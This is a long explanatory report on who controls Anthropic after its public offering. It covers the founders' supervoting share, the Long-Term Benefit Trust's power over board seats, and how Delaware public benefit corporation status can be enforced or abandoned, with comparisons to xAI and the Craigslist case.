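The arithmetic changes if the founders split. A refusal needs four of the seven founders, so investors must persuade four not to vote against them. Suppose three founders vote against, two vote in favor and two abstain, and each treats their personal stock the same way. No position has a majority of the founders, so the Class F votes follow the Class A votes, about 90% of which are in favor. The proposal then gets about 87% of the total voting power.

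That still might not be enough, because Founder LLC would also have a separate vote as the holder of Class F, and the tie-break may not apply to that vote. Libnanews notes that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, and giving up the share could well be one of them.

Investors in this position would do better to lobby the trustees. The trust can replace the directors it elects, and a board with a new majority could dismiss the chief executive, withdraw the model and restore the policy. The founders' share and votes would not change, but the votes would give them much less power.

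### Who chooses the seven directors

Shortly before the offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was vacant.

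Since the offering, the founders have controlled three board seats through the general vote. The trust elects the other four, but Zinner reports that one of them needs an additional approval, apparently from a board committee. Without that seat, the trustees and the founders choose three directors each, and the seventh director decides any dispute between them. If the committee can refuse the trustees' candidate, the trust's majority depends partly on people the trust is supposed to oversee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company".

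An empty seat has much the same effect. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The trust had a right to a majority of the board, but because of its own delay, it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors during those months. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, except where he had a conflict of interest.

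The trustees' power to remove the directors they elect is the main written power that an independent body at Anthropic can use if management departs from the mission. The trustees can use it without proving a breach. The planned staggered board could weaken this power if it also covers the trust's directors, unless the certificate lets the trust remove them mid-term without cause.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain events. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice doesn't stop a transaction, but it gives the trustees time to act through the board.

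### How the thresholds changed, 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised the trust power over a share of the board that would grow to a majority. It called the trust experimental and described a stockholder supermajority's power to change it as a "failsafe". Morley and colleagues explained that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and as more powerful technology increased the need for commitment, but they did not publish the percentages.

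The first numbers came from the certificate of incorporation. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, obtained a copy from the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, his post about it, quotes a clause with two alternative routes. One needed all of the following:

- 75% of the founders' shares
- 50% of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors held
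- 75% of the other voting preferred stock

The alternative was 85% of all the stock entitled to vote generally. Both counts excluded nonvoting preferred stock, and the 85% count also excluded any Class T votes. These thresholds were fixed, whereas Anthropic had described thresholds that would rise. Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic had meant this clause, its description was "odd and misleading", and suggested that Anthropic might have meant the unpublished trust agreement instead. The March 2025 version kept the same thresholds.

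Stein-Perlman also found a provision under which Class T appeared to last forever unless the trust chose to convert it, which struck him as "crazy". Two years later, loops read the conversion clause similarly, as requiring the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. This seems to contradict the failsafe, and so does Delaware's rule on class votes. Because the trust is the only holder of Class T, the rule should give it a veto over any amendment that strips its power, even one with 85% support.

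Both can be true if the override is in the trust agreement, which could oblige the trustees to go along with a large enough stockholder majority or let the stockholders rewrite the trust's terms directly. By elimination, loops concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in that agreement. Neither the trust agreement nor the related voting agreement, which might constrain how the trust chooses directors, was public in October 2026.

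The trustees could probably have claimed a majority of the board much sooner than they did. The certificate entitled the trust to its full number of directors by May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than $13 billion by late 2024. Zinner dates the trust's right to four seats to February 2026, and Anthropic announced in April, when Narasimhan joined, that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's record, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

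Under the March 2025 version of the certificate, certain decisions could require either the consent of the preferred stockholders' director or the votes of at least 61% of the directors. On a board of five, 61% means four people, so three directors chosen by the trust couldn't have carried those decisions alone. The decisions were listed in an investors' agreement that Anthropic kept private. By September 2026 the clause was no longer in the certificate, though loops suspects that the private agreement still gave the investors' director some powers.

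The public offering ended the preferred stockholders' role in the structure and expanded the founders' role. The Legal 500 found that the first confidential draft of the S-1 had no founders' share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the founders' share, Class F, in a later draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company, which explains why the founders needed a special share to keep a majority.

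### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Investors still held the "kill switch", the power to overrule the trust, when Fortune reported on Fried and Reiter's paper in June 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, that power has since moved to the founders and employees together.

The Class F share has no vote on the directors the trust elects, and the Class E shares vote only on "certain limited matters". The founders and employees therefore can't overrule the trust by reversing an appointment or reinstating a director the trustees have removed. At most they can change or abolish the trust's power to make such decisions.

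Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the Class E votes as covering "specified protections". This sounds like a veto that would prevent anyone from changing a listed protection without employees' agreement. The founders already have a majority of the general vote. If changing the trust requires both that majority and employees' agreement, the founders and employees can change it together over public investors' objections, but the founders can't change it alone.

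They would still have to get past the board, which must propose any amendment to the certificate, and the trustees could replace directors who favored the change before they proposed it. The trust's separate vote as the holder of Class T would be another obstacle. Only a failsafe that doesn't require the trustees' consent would remove both. Anthropic had one before the offering, so the most likely version of Mowshowitz's claim is that the company kept the failsafe and changed who can use it. Confirming this would require reading the filing itself, rather than a summary, for the amendment terms for Class T, which Libnanews notes are separate from the terms that end Class F.

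Such a change would matter most if managers abandoned the mission. The founders needed the preferred investors or 85% of the votes to abolish the trust under the old thresholds, but would need only their staff's support under the new ones. Anthropic has recruited many employees who believe in the mission, and they might refuse. But employees also own stock, depend on the founders for their jobs and may share the judgment that led the company astray. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit board responsible for the mission. Anthropic's founders may have a weaker financial motive than usual for abolishing the trust, since The Straits Times reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But the pledge wouldn't restrain founders who believed the trustees were wrong about safety.

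The directors would still have some duties if the trust's share were abolished. According to KSL, Anthropic wrote its terms to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and even if Class T passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Removing the company's PBC status requires a vote separate from the terms of Class F and Class T.

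### Whether the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argues that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety above profit, but kept the trust agreement private and disclosed that stockholders could override the trustees. If the necessary majority was low, or if a few large investors could supply it, the trustees would have power only as long as stockholders accepted how they used it.

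Stein-Perlman's critics replied that the required majority wasn't low. An 85% threshold lets holders of just over 15% of the votes block a change, and the alternative route gave the founders a veto. Amazon and Google, the investors people worried about most, held no voting shares. Others argued that the trust is a reasonable backstop even if it never overrides anyone, because Anthropic consults the trustees about changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release.

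One commenter described a more hostile scenario, in which an activist investor buys enough stock to reach the supermajority, ends the trust, installs managers who put profit first, and sells once the price rises. The founders' share has since made this much harder, because no outside buyer can now win even a simple majority of the general vote, however many shares it buys.

The replies address the worry about investors better than the worry about secrecy. They rely on thresholds in a certificate that Anthropic has since replaced, and the trust agreement could contain lower ones. The trustees' best-known decisions are appointments that management welcomed, so their record doesn't yet show what would happen in a dispute. They were also slow to claim a majority and to fill the vacant seat, which counts against them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but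 he doubts the trustees' expertise and sees the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Without that expertise, they might not recognize a dangerous decision and so wouldn't vote to stop it.

### Enforcing the trust and removing trustees

Neglecting their legal duties as trustees is the only kind of conduct for which a court could clearly remove someone from this structure. As a purpose trust, the LTBT has no beneficiaries who could sue over such neglect. Delaware law lets the trust document name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if it doesn't. Anthropic's trust agreement gives the job to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough part of the equity for long enough.

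The holding requirement probably excludes people who bought in November 2026, at least for now. If the test counts equity rather than votes, Amazon and Google might qualify even though they have no vote in general elections. The founders are also obvious candidates because they have owned large stakes for years. Members of the public who fear an unsafe release have no claim.

Delaware's general trust statute also lets the Court of Chancery remove a trustee, on its own initiative or at the request of the trust's creator, another trustee or a beneficiary. The grounds include a breach of trust, a lack of cooperation that seriously impairs the trust's work, and a trustee's unfitness or unwillingness to do the job. Anthropic's departure from its mission isn't itself a ground, so a petitioner would have to show that the trustee failed to respond to it properly. Courts generally give trustees considerable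 discretion. Removal would lead to a new trustee but wouldn't change the Class T stock.

A dissenting trustee is the most plausible person to bring such a case on the mission's behalf, because a trustee has both the right to petition the court and access to the evidence. But trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and a majority of the existing trustees makes each appointment. A trustee who sued the others could be out of office within a year, before the court ruled.

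## Enforcing or ending public benefit corporation status in Delaware

A Delaware public benefit corporation keeps that status even if it breaches its duties as one. Only stockholders can sue the directors over the breach, and no state official can revoke a company's status for failing its mission. The status ends when the board proposes giving it up and the stockholders vote to do so. Nobody has to show that the mission failed, and the people voting may be the ones who neglected it.

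### The eight sections

The Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013 by adding subchapter XV, sections 361 to 368, to the state's corporation law. Lawmakers rewrote parts of it in 2020, so older descriptions can mislead readers about who may sue and how a company leaves. The current text, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, contains these rules:

| Section | Rule |
| --- | --- |
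| 361 | A PBC follows ordinary Delaware corporate law unless the subchapter adds or changes a requirement |
| 362 | The certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit and identify the company as a PBC |
| 363 | A PBC can't merge with a nonprofit nonstock corporation |
| 364 | Stock certificates and certain notices must identify the company as a PBC |
| 365 | Directors must balance three sets of interests, and have a strong defense if they decide without a conflict |
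| 366 | The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years |
| 367 | Only stockholders who own enough stock may sue over the balancing duty |
| 368 | The subchapter doesn't change the law for other corporations |

A public benefit is a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. The company writes its own benefit and can change it while remaining a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) read the copies of Anthropic's certificate that Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 refers to the long-term benefit of humanity. A company whose conduct no longer fitted its stated benefit could use the same procedure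 to change the benefit, although Anthropic's change looks harmless.

The report to stockholders has four parts: the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board controls all four. Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty report and doesn't require an outside audit or publication, though a company can impose either requirement on itself in its certificate or bylaws. A report could still help a plaintiff if, for example, the board set an objective of finishing dangerous-capability tests before every release and then reported that it had missed some. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to suits to enforce the board's balancing duty, so its wording would let a holder of a single share sue to obtain a missing report.

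### The balancing duty and the directors' defense

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but it does not assign weights to them. A board can favor any of them over the others in a particular decision, as long as it considered all three.

The directors have met their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and didn't make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to the deference that Delaware judges give to directors of ordinary corporations. If one investor sued Anthropic's directors over revenue lost by delaying the training of its next model, and another sued them for approving a model before the safety staff were satisfied, a judge would apply the same three conditions to both suits and wouldn't decide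 whether the directors had struck the right balance.

A plaintiff's best chance is probably the first condition, because directors who approved a release without seeing the safety assessment would struggle to show that they had informed themselves. The conflict condition is harder to use against founders, because owning stock doesn't by itself create a conflict under section 365 unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Dario and Daniela Amodei each hold more than 240 million Class A shares, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express. Each holding is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If they voted as directors for a lucrative, risky release, a plaintiff would need more than those holdings to show a conflict.

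Directors who lose in court may still owe no damages, because Delaware corporations can adopt a clause that frees directors from paying them for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest counts as neither disloyal nor in bad faith for this purpose. Before 2020, a company had to write that treatment into its certificate. It now applies by default, so a company that wants its directors to be personally liable for neglecting the mission has to say so in its certificate.

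Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to people just because the company's conduct affects their interests. If a criminal used one of Anthropic's models to empty someone's bank account, the victim might have a negligence claim against the company but couldn't sue the directors for balancing interests badly.

### Who can sue, and what it costs to qualify

Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national securities exchange, they need the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. They must meet the test on the day they sue.

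At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. Reuters, in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion, not counting options and similar rights to future shares. At that value, a 2% stake would cost about $22 billion, or 11,000 times the $2 million threshold.

| Test | Shares needed | Value |
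| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million, at the $83 offer price | About 24,100 | $2 million |
| $2 million, at the first-day close of $97.17 | About 20,600 | $2 million |
| 2% of outstanding shares, at $83 | About 265 million | About $22 billion |

The first-day close comes from CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Plaintiffs need fewer shares as the price rises and more if it collapses after an accident, when stockholders are most likely to sue. At $40 a share, they would need 50,000.

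No single founder owns 2% of Anthropic, but a hundred investors with 241 shares each could together qualify to sue to enforce the balancing duty. Going public therefore made that duty much easier to enforce. OpenAI Group isn't listed, so its stockholders must still meet the 2% test, though Reuters expects it to seek a listing as early as next year.

Amazon and Google own far more stock than Section 367 requires to sue over the balancing duty. Their Class N stock has no general vote, but the threshold depends on shares owned, not votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't meet it, since its one Class T share has no claim on profits and no market. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the mission, but they can't sue them over the balancing duty unless they join stockholders who own enough stock.

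Most balancing suits would be derivative, meaning that stockholders sue on the company's behalf. Section 327 of the corporation law requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the conduct, or to have received it later by inheritance or in a similar way. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 therefore can't bring a derivative suit over the company's decision that February to drop its commitment to pause. Employees and early investors might be able to. An advocacy group that wants to challenge future decisions would have to buy its $2 million of stock before the decision it objects to. Derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to sue first, or persuade the court that asking would be pointless.

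Under the earlier wording in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), stockholders who met the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", which arguably left smaller stockholders free to try a direct suit. The current section bars plaintiffs below the threshold from bringing any kind of action to enforce the balancing duty.

### What a court could order

If stockholders proved a breach, the Court of Chancery could declare that the directors had violated their duty, block a transaction or release that hadn't yet happened, or require the board to decide again with proper information. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company. A judge would be reluctant to set safety thresholds or supervise a laboratory's tests. Delaware law lets the court remove a director in narrow circumstances after an earlier judgment for disloyalty, but a failure to balance the required interests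 by a director with no conflict of interest would be unlikely to justify removal. None of these orders would end the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

No balancing suit appears to have reached a judgment on the merits in the 13 years since Delaware created the form. Few PBCs are publicly traded. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. The directors' defense also discourages plaintiffs, who must pay for a case with little prospect of damages. So nobody knows how strictly a judge would apply the defense's conditions to a company that warns its own product could be catastrophic. A judge might well expect its directors to inform themselves more thoroughly than an eyewear company's directors.

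### Whether an official can revoke the status

Nothing in sections 361 to 368 lets a Delaware official revoke PBC status. The Secretary of State accepts a company's filings but doesn't check whether it pursues its stated benefit, and the company reports on that benefit to its stockholders, not to the state. B Corp certification, which people sometimes confuse with PBC status, is a private label that the nonprofit B Lab awards and can withdraw. Losing it doesn't change a company's legal duties.

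Under section 284, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's certificate of incorporation for abusing or misusing its corporate powers. Judges have reserved this for serious cases, such as sustained fraud or lawbreaking, and a disputed judgment about AI safety would fall well short. Revocation would end the corporation's existence instead of turning it into an ordinary company. A court would then have to oversee the disposal of its assets, including an AI developer's models, and a buyer might have no public benefit duty.

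### The vote to leave

Until 2020, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to drop its status or to merge into a company without it. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) set special votes for such changes. Lawmakers repealed them in 2020, and section 363 now contains only a ban on mergers with nonprofits. The repeal also made it easier for ordinary corporations to become PBCs. Veeva, which had gone public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, became a PBC in 2021.

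A company can now end its public benefit status by removing the public benefit provisions from its certificate through the ordinary amendment procedure. Once it files the amendment with the state, the balancing duty no longer applies to later decisions. Merging into an ordinary corporation or moving to another state normally requires the same board and stockholder approvals.

The founders' 50.1% share at Anthropic is enough on its own to pass an amendment removing the public benefit provisions. Public investors probably couldn't block the amendment through a separate class vote, because it wouldn't change the rights attached to the Class A shares.

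Under the repealed two-thirds rule, public investors could have blocked the change if nearly all of them opposed it. The founders have about 61.3% of the vote, counting their personal stock, so they would have needed about one in seven of the remaining Class A votes.

A certificate can make amendments harder than the statute does, and Anthropic has used that option before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a clause in the pre-offering version that required large stockholder majorities and at least 75% of the board to change the terms of the trust's share or the amendment rules. A similar clause covering the stated public benefit would prevent the founders from making the decision alone. So would a separate vote for employees, if the protections on which Class E holders vote include PBC status. Without either, the remaining obstacle is the board, where the trustees could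 replace directors who wanted to end PBC status. That status is therefore fairly secure while the trust keeps its board majority and uses it, but easy to remove once the trust is gone.

Stockholders who were outvoted on ending public benefit corporation status could sue if the founders had gained something from the change that other investors didn't share, since Delaware courts sometimes review a controlling stockholder's transactions for fairness. But they would have trouble saying what they had lost, because ending the status obliges directors to put stockholders' interests first, which most investors would count as a gain.

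### How xAI left

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of an AI developer giving up benefit status. It chose Nevada, not Delaware, and incorporated there in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment, "taken as a whole". According to The Decoder, Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

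In May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, xAI filed papers with Nevada's secretary of state that ended its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It had been a PBC for little more than a year. The filing was public but drew no attention. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC alongside Anthropic, and Musk's own lawyer described it as one in court papers against OpenAI.

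In August 2025, CNBC reported that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had found state records showing that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. A summary of that report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The timing fits that accusation but doesn't prove it, since xAI could also have dropped the status because it found the reporting duty a nuisance or was preparing to raise money.

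Very few people could have objected. Nevada's statute broadly follows a model act that many states have adopted. The act requires a two-thirds stockholder vote to end the status, and it lets mainly the company's own stockholders and directors sue over the public benefit. xAI was private, and its investors had backed Musk personally. Users of Grok, its chatbot, and people worried about its safety had no vote and no claim. They might have realized from the missing reports that something had changed, but only if they had noticed that no report had appeared.

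Anthropic couldn't give up its public benefit corporation status as quietly. A listed company has to send its stockholders a formal disclosure document before such a change takes effect, and Anthropic would presumably also drop "PBC" from its name. Critics would have weeks to organize, and the trustees could act through the board, but public notice wouldn't give anyone outside the company a vote.

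### Whom the form protects

Critics think that public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors more than the mission. The board chooses how the benefit is worded and how success is measured, and it has a generous legal defense if it fails by its own measures. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Fried argues, according to Fortune, that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC doesn't solve its underlying governance problem. The 2020 amendments strengthen the critics' case because they reduced directors' exposure to liability and removed the special vote that had made it harder to give up PBC status.

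Defenders reply that the form was meant to give directors freedom, and that directors who care about a mission need it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cited Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example to the Associated Press. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest and turned him down. The equivalent for an AI company would be a very high bid from a buyer who plans to remove its safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic described PBC status as only a "baseline" that gives its board "legal latitude", and it added the trust because directors aren't obliged to use that latitude.

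The form also protects directors in less dramatic cases. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. An investor who bought after that warning would have a weak complaint if the company postponed a model. By contrast, Google's motto "Don't Be Evil," which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, had no legal force, so it neither bound directors nor gave them a defense.

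As its defenders say, public benefit corporation status helps directors who want to put the mission first but fear that investors will sue them. It does little to restrain directors who have stopped caring about the mission, because they have the same latitude to release a model early. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their models' guardrails as competition grew from Chinese open models that answer almost anything. If Anthropic did, a stockholder with $2 million of its stock could sue, but the directors could plausibly reply that losing the market to less careful rivals would be worse for humanity. A judge who found that they had considered the question honestly would probably have to accept that answer.

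## Whether protections carry implied conditions

None of the written conditions for ending Anthropic's founders' share depends on the mission. A critic who wants the founders to lose control for abandoning the mission therefore has to argue that the share carried an unwritten condition from the start.

The argument for implied conditions starts with why people accepted founder control. Anthropic's share-offering filing presented the seven co-founders as stewards of its mission, and investors then bought stock that could never outvote them. The Class F share looks more like an office than like property. It pays its holders nothing, and Anthropic takes it back without compensation once too few founders remain, which makes sense if the founders hold control only because of who they are and what they intend to do with it. The public relied on the same account. Employees joined, and officials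 gave some latitude to a company that called its own product potentially catastrophic, partly because people devoted to safety ran it. If the founders drop the mission, they keep control without providing the stewardship that justified it. Courts take similar complaints seriously in other areas of law. A trustee who uses a trust for personal ends can be removed, and someone who gets nothing in return under a contract can often get out of it.

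Delaware and federal law offer four ways to bring this complaint to court. Each would help a plaintiff against some founder conduct, but none is likely to end the founders' share just because they stopped putting safety first.

### The implied covenant of good faith

Delaware courts hold that every contract includes an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which forbids one side from acting in bad faith to deprive the other of what it bargained for. They treat a certificate of incorporation as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so Anthropic's Class A holders could invoke the covenant, but members of the public could not because they aren't parties to the contract. The covenant fills gaps in a contract and doesn't apply where the written terms cover the matter.

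The Delaware Supreme Court read the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing narrowly in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors*, decided in January 2026. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris Health, a maker of medical robots, for $3.4 billion plus later payments that depended on regulatory milestones. The contract tied the milestones to one approval route at the US Food and Drug Administration, known as 510(k). The agency then required a different route for one of the robots, and Johnson & Johnson didn't pursue it. A trial judge held that the implied covenant obliged the company to take the new route, since this would have preserved the bargain at little extra cost. The Supreme Court reversed. It found no gap to fill, because the agency's change was foreseeable and other clauses put that risk on the sellers, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Reed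 Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court explains the limits of the implied covenant* quotes the court as calling the covenant "a narrow gap-filling tool of last resort".

*Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that the implied covenant of good faith applies only when an unforeseeable event exposes a gap in the contract or when the contract gives one side discretion, which that side must then use in good faith.

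Anthropic could foresee a departure from its mission. It created its trust because it feared that commercial pressure would cause one, and it described that fear to investors. Its certificate also lists the events that end the founders' share. A judge would probably conclude that the people who wrote the list knew the company might depart from its mission and chose to leave that out.

Delaware courts have other reasons for refusing to add terms to a certificate. Thousands of investors buy shares relying on the public text without negotiating with one another, so a court can't look for a private understanding that they all shared. Stockholders can amend the certificate by a set procedure, and a judge who added a term would bypass the board and the voters. The corporation statute also lets a certificate make voting rights depend on outside events, including a decision by a named person or body,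 but the certificate has to state clearly how the event affects the votes. Anthropic could have written that Class F loses its votes if the trustees find that the founders have abandoned the mission. A court that implied such a term would be supplying what the statute requires the company to state.

The implied covenant is more useful against attempts to evade the written sunset. Suppose only two founders still worked at Anthropic, and the board put a third on the payroll with no duties to keep the count at three. The company would be using its discretion over employment to defeat a term promised to Class A holders. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes a comparable claim that a buyer may have breached the covenant by apparently failing to collect customer payments to avoid paying the sellers. A judge who accepted the comparison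 would order Anthropic to follow the sunset as written.

### Lawful acts with an unfair purpose

In 1971 dissident stockholders of Chris-Craft Industries planned to challenge the company's directors at its annual meeting. The directors used their lawful power over the bylaws to move the meeting to a small town in upstate New York and bring it forward from January to early December, which left the dissidents too little time to campaign. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft*, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". More recent decisions have made this principle part of a general test of whether directors who interfered with a vote had a proper motive and acted reasonably.

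The principle lets a court undo an act. Anthropic's founders take no new action by continuing to hold a share that the certificate gives them, so a court would have nothing to undo. The principle could apply if the founders admitted successors to Founder LLC just as the count of eligible founders fell below three, or if the board rushed through a stockholder vote while the trustees were filling an empty seat.

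A plaintiff also has to show unfairness measured against the original bargain. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) applied Schnell to the classified-ads company Craigslist. Its two controlling owners had staggered the board so that eBay, the only other stockholder, could no longer elect a director by itself. The judge found no inequity because eBay had agreed to lose its veto over such changes if it competed with Craigslist, and had then launched a competing site. Anthropic's public investors likewise accepted the founders' voting power when they bought their shares.

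### What controlling holders owe

Under Delaware law, controlling stockholders owe fiduciary duties, as directors do. When a controller stands on both sides of a deal with the company, or takes a personal financial benefit from it, a court may require the controller to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both process and price.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made that review easier to avoid. Previously, a controller generally needed approval from both the independent directors and the other stockholders to avoid it. Under the amended section 144 of the corporation law, either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. The amendment also bars damages against controllers for mere carelessness. It defines a controller as someone who holds most of the votes, is entitled to fill most board seats, or holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial power. Founder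 LLC almost certainly qualifies, and the trust may too, because it can elect a majority of the board. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that Delaware's Supreme Court has upheld the amendment.

The statute still leaves room for suits. In *Dodiya*, the first ruling on the new safe harbors, the Court of Chancery refused in August 2026 to apply them at the start of the case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) calls the facts egregious, but the judge still dismissed most of the directors because the company's certificate shielded them from damages.

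A careless model release at Anthropic would fall outside this body of law because it isn't a deal between the founders and the company. If the release raised profits, the founders would gain through their Class A stock in the same proportion as other stockholders.

Keeping the share does not breach any duty either. Delaware controllers may generally vote as they like, and may refuse to sell or give up their votes. But a 2024 decision about the retailer Sears Hometown held that a controller who votes to change how a company is run must not knowingly or through gross negligence harm the company or its other stockholders. If Anthropic's founders voted to end its PBC status, a plaintiff could argue that they broke this rule, though the 2025 amendment rules out damages for harm caused by gross negligence.

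A plaintiff would have a much better case if the founders received money. If Anthropic paid them to give up a share that it is entitled to take back for nothing, or if a merger gave them a premium for their votes, they would be on both sides of the deal. The court could unwind the payment or make the founders return it. It would be reviewing what they were paid for control, and whether they had been good stewards would hardly matter.

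The PBC statute's special defense for directors wouldn't protect the founders here. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) points out that the defense covers directors' decisions and doesn't settle claims over a controlling stockholder's own conduct. Dario and Daniela Amodei could therefore have the defense for votes they cast as directors but not for votes they cast through Founder LLC.

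### Craigslist, if it had been a public benefit corporation

The Craigslist judgment is the best-known Delaware ruling against owners who claimed to be protecting a mission. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran the site largely as a community service. Most ads were free, and the company earned its money from job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. eBay bought a 28.4% stake in 2004 and launched a rival site, Kijiji, in 2007. On New Year's Day 2008 the two men took three steps against it:

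- They staggered the board.
- They adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which kept eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake in one piece.
- They offered one new share for every five on which a stockholder gave the company a right of first refusal. They accepted their own offer and eBay declined it, which cut its stake to 24.9%.

Chandler let the staggered board stand and struck down the other two measures. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the poison pill would protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. Chandler admired their wish to serve communities, but held that directors of a for-profit corporation can't use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximizing stockholders' wealth.

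PBC status would remove that objection. The Court of Chancery made this clear in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, the first case on what PBC directors owe stockholders when they sell control. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was close to breaching its debt terms. A committee of three independent directors approved a rescue that would raise two existing investors' stake from about a quarter of the stock to about 85%. Holders of more than half the stock had demanded a vote but never got one. The judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that PBC directors can't have a duty to pursue only the best price when the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. The plaintiffs had challenged the search for better financing but alleged nothing about how the committee informed itself on the public benefit or the people affected.

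Simmerman and colleagues, whose firm represents Anthropic, expect boards that follow a sound process to have considerable protection after this ruling. Gibson Dunn is more cautious because the complaint was thin and contained damaging concessions. The judge also did not decide whether courts should review the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing when the board sells control.

A stated public benefit would also have given Craigslist better evidence. Its owners had only their own testimony about a culture, and the judge called that culture "a fiction". A public benefit corporation can cite a purpose written into its certificate before the dispute.

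But the owners also lost on grounds that PBC status wouldn't have changed. The judge found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He also found that the pill was poorly suited to its supposed aim of preserving the culture, because the two men could do that themselves for as long as they held a majority, whether or not eBay sold. And since they had received new shares from their own offer, he required them to prove that the offer was entirely fair, which they failed to do. The PBC defense covers only directors without a conflict of interest, so they would still have had to prove the offer was fair.

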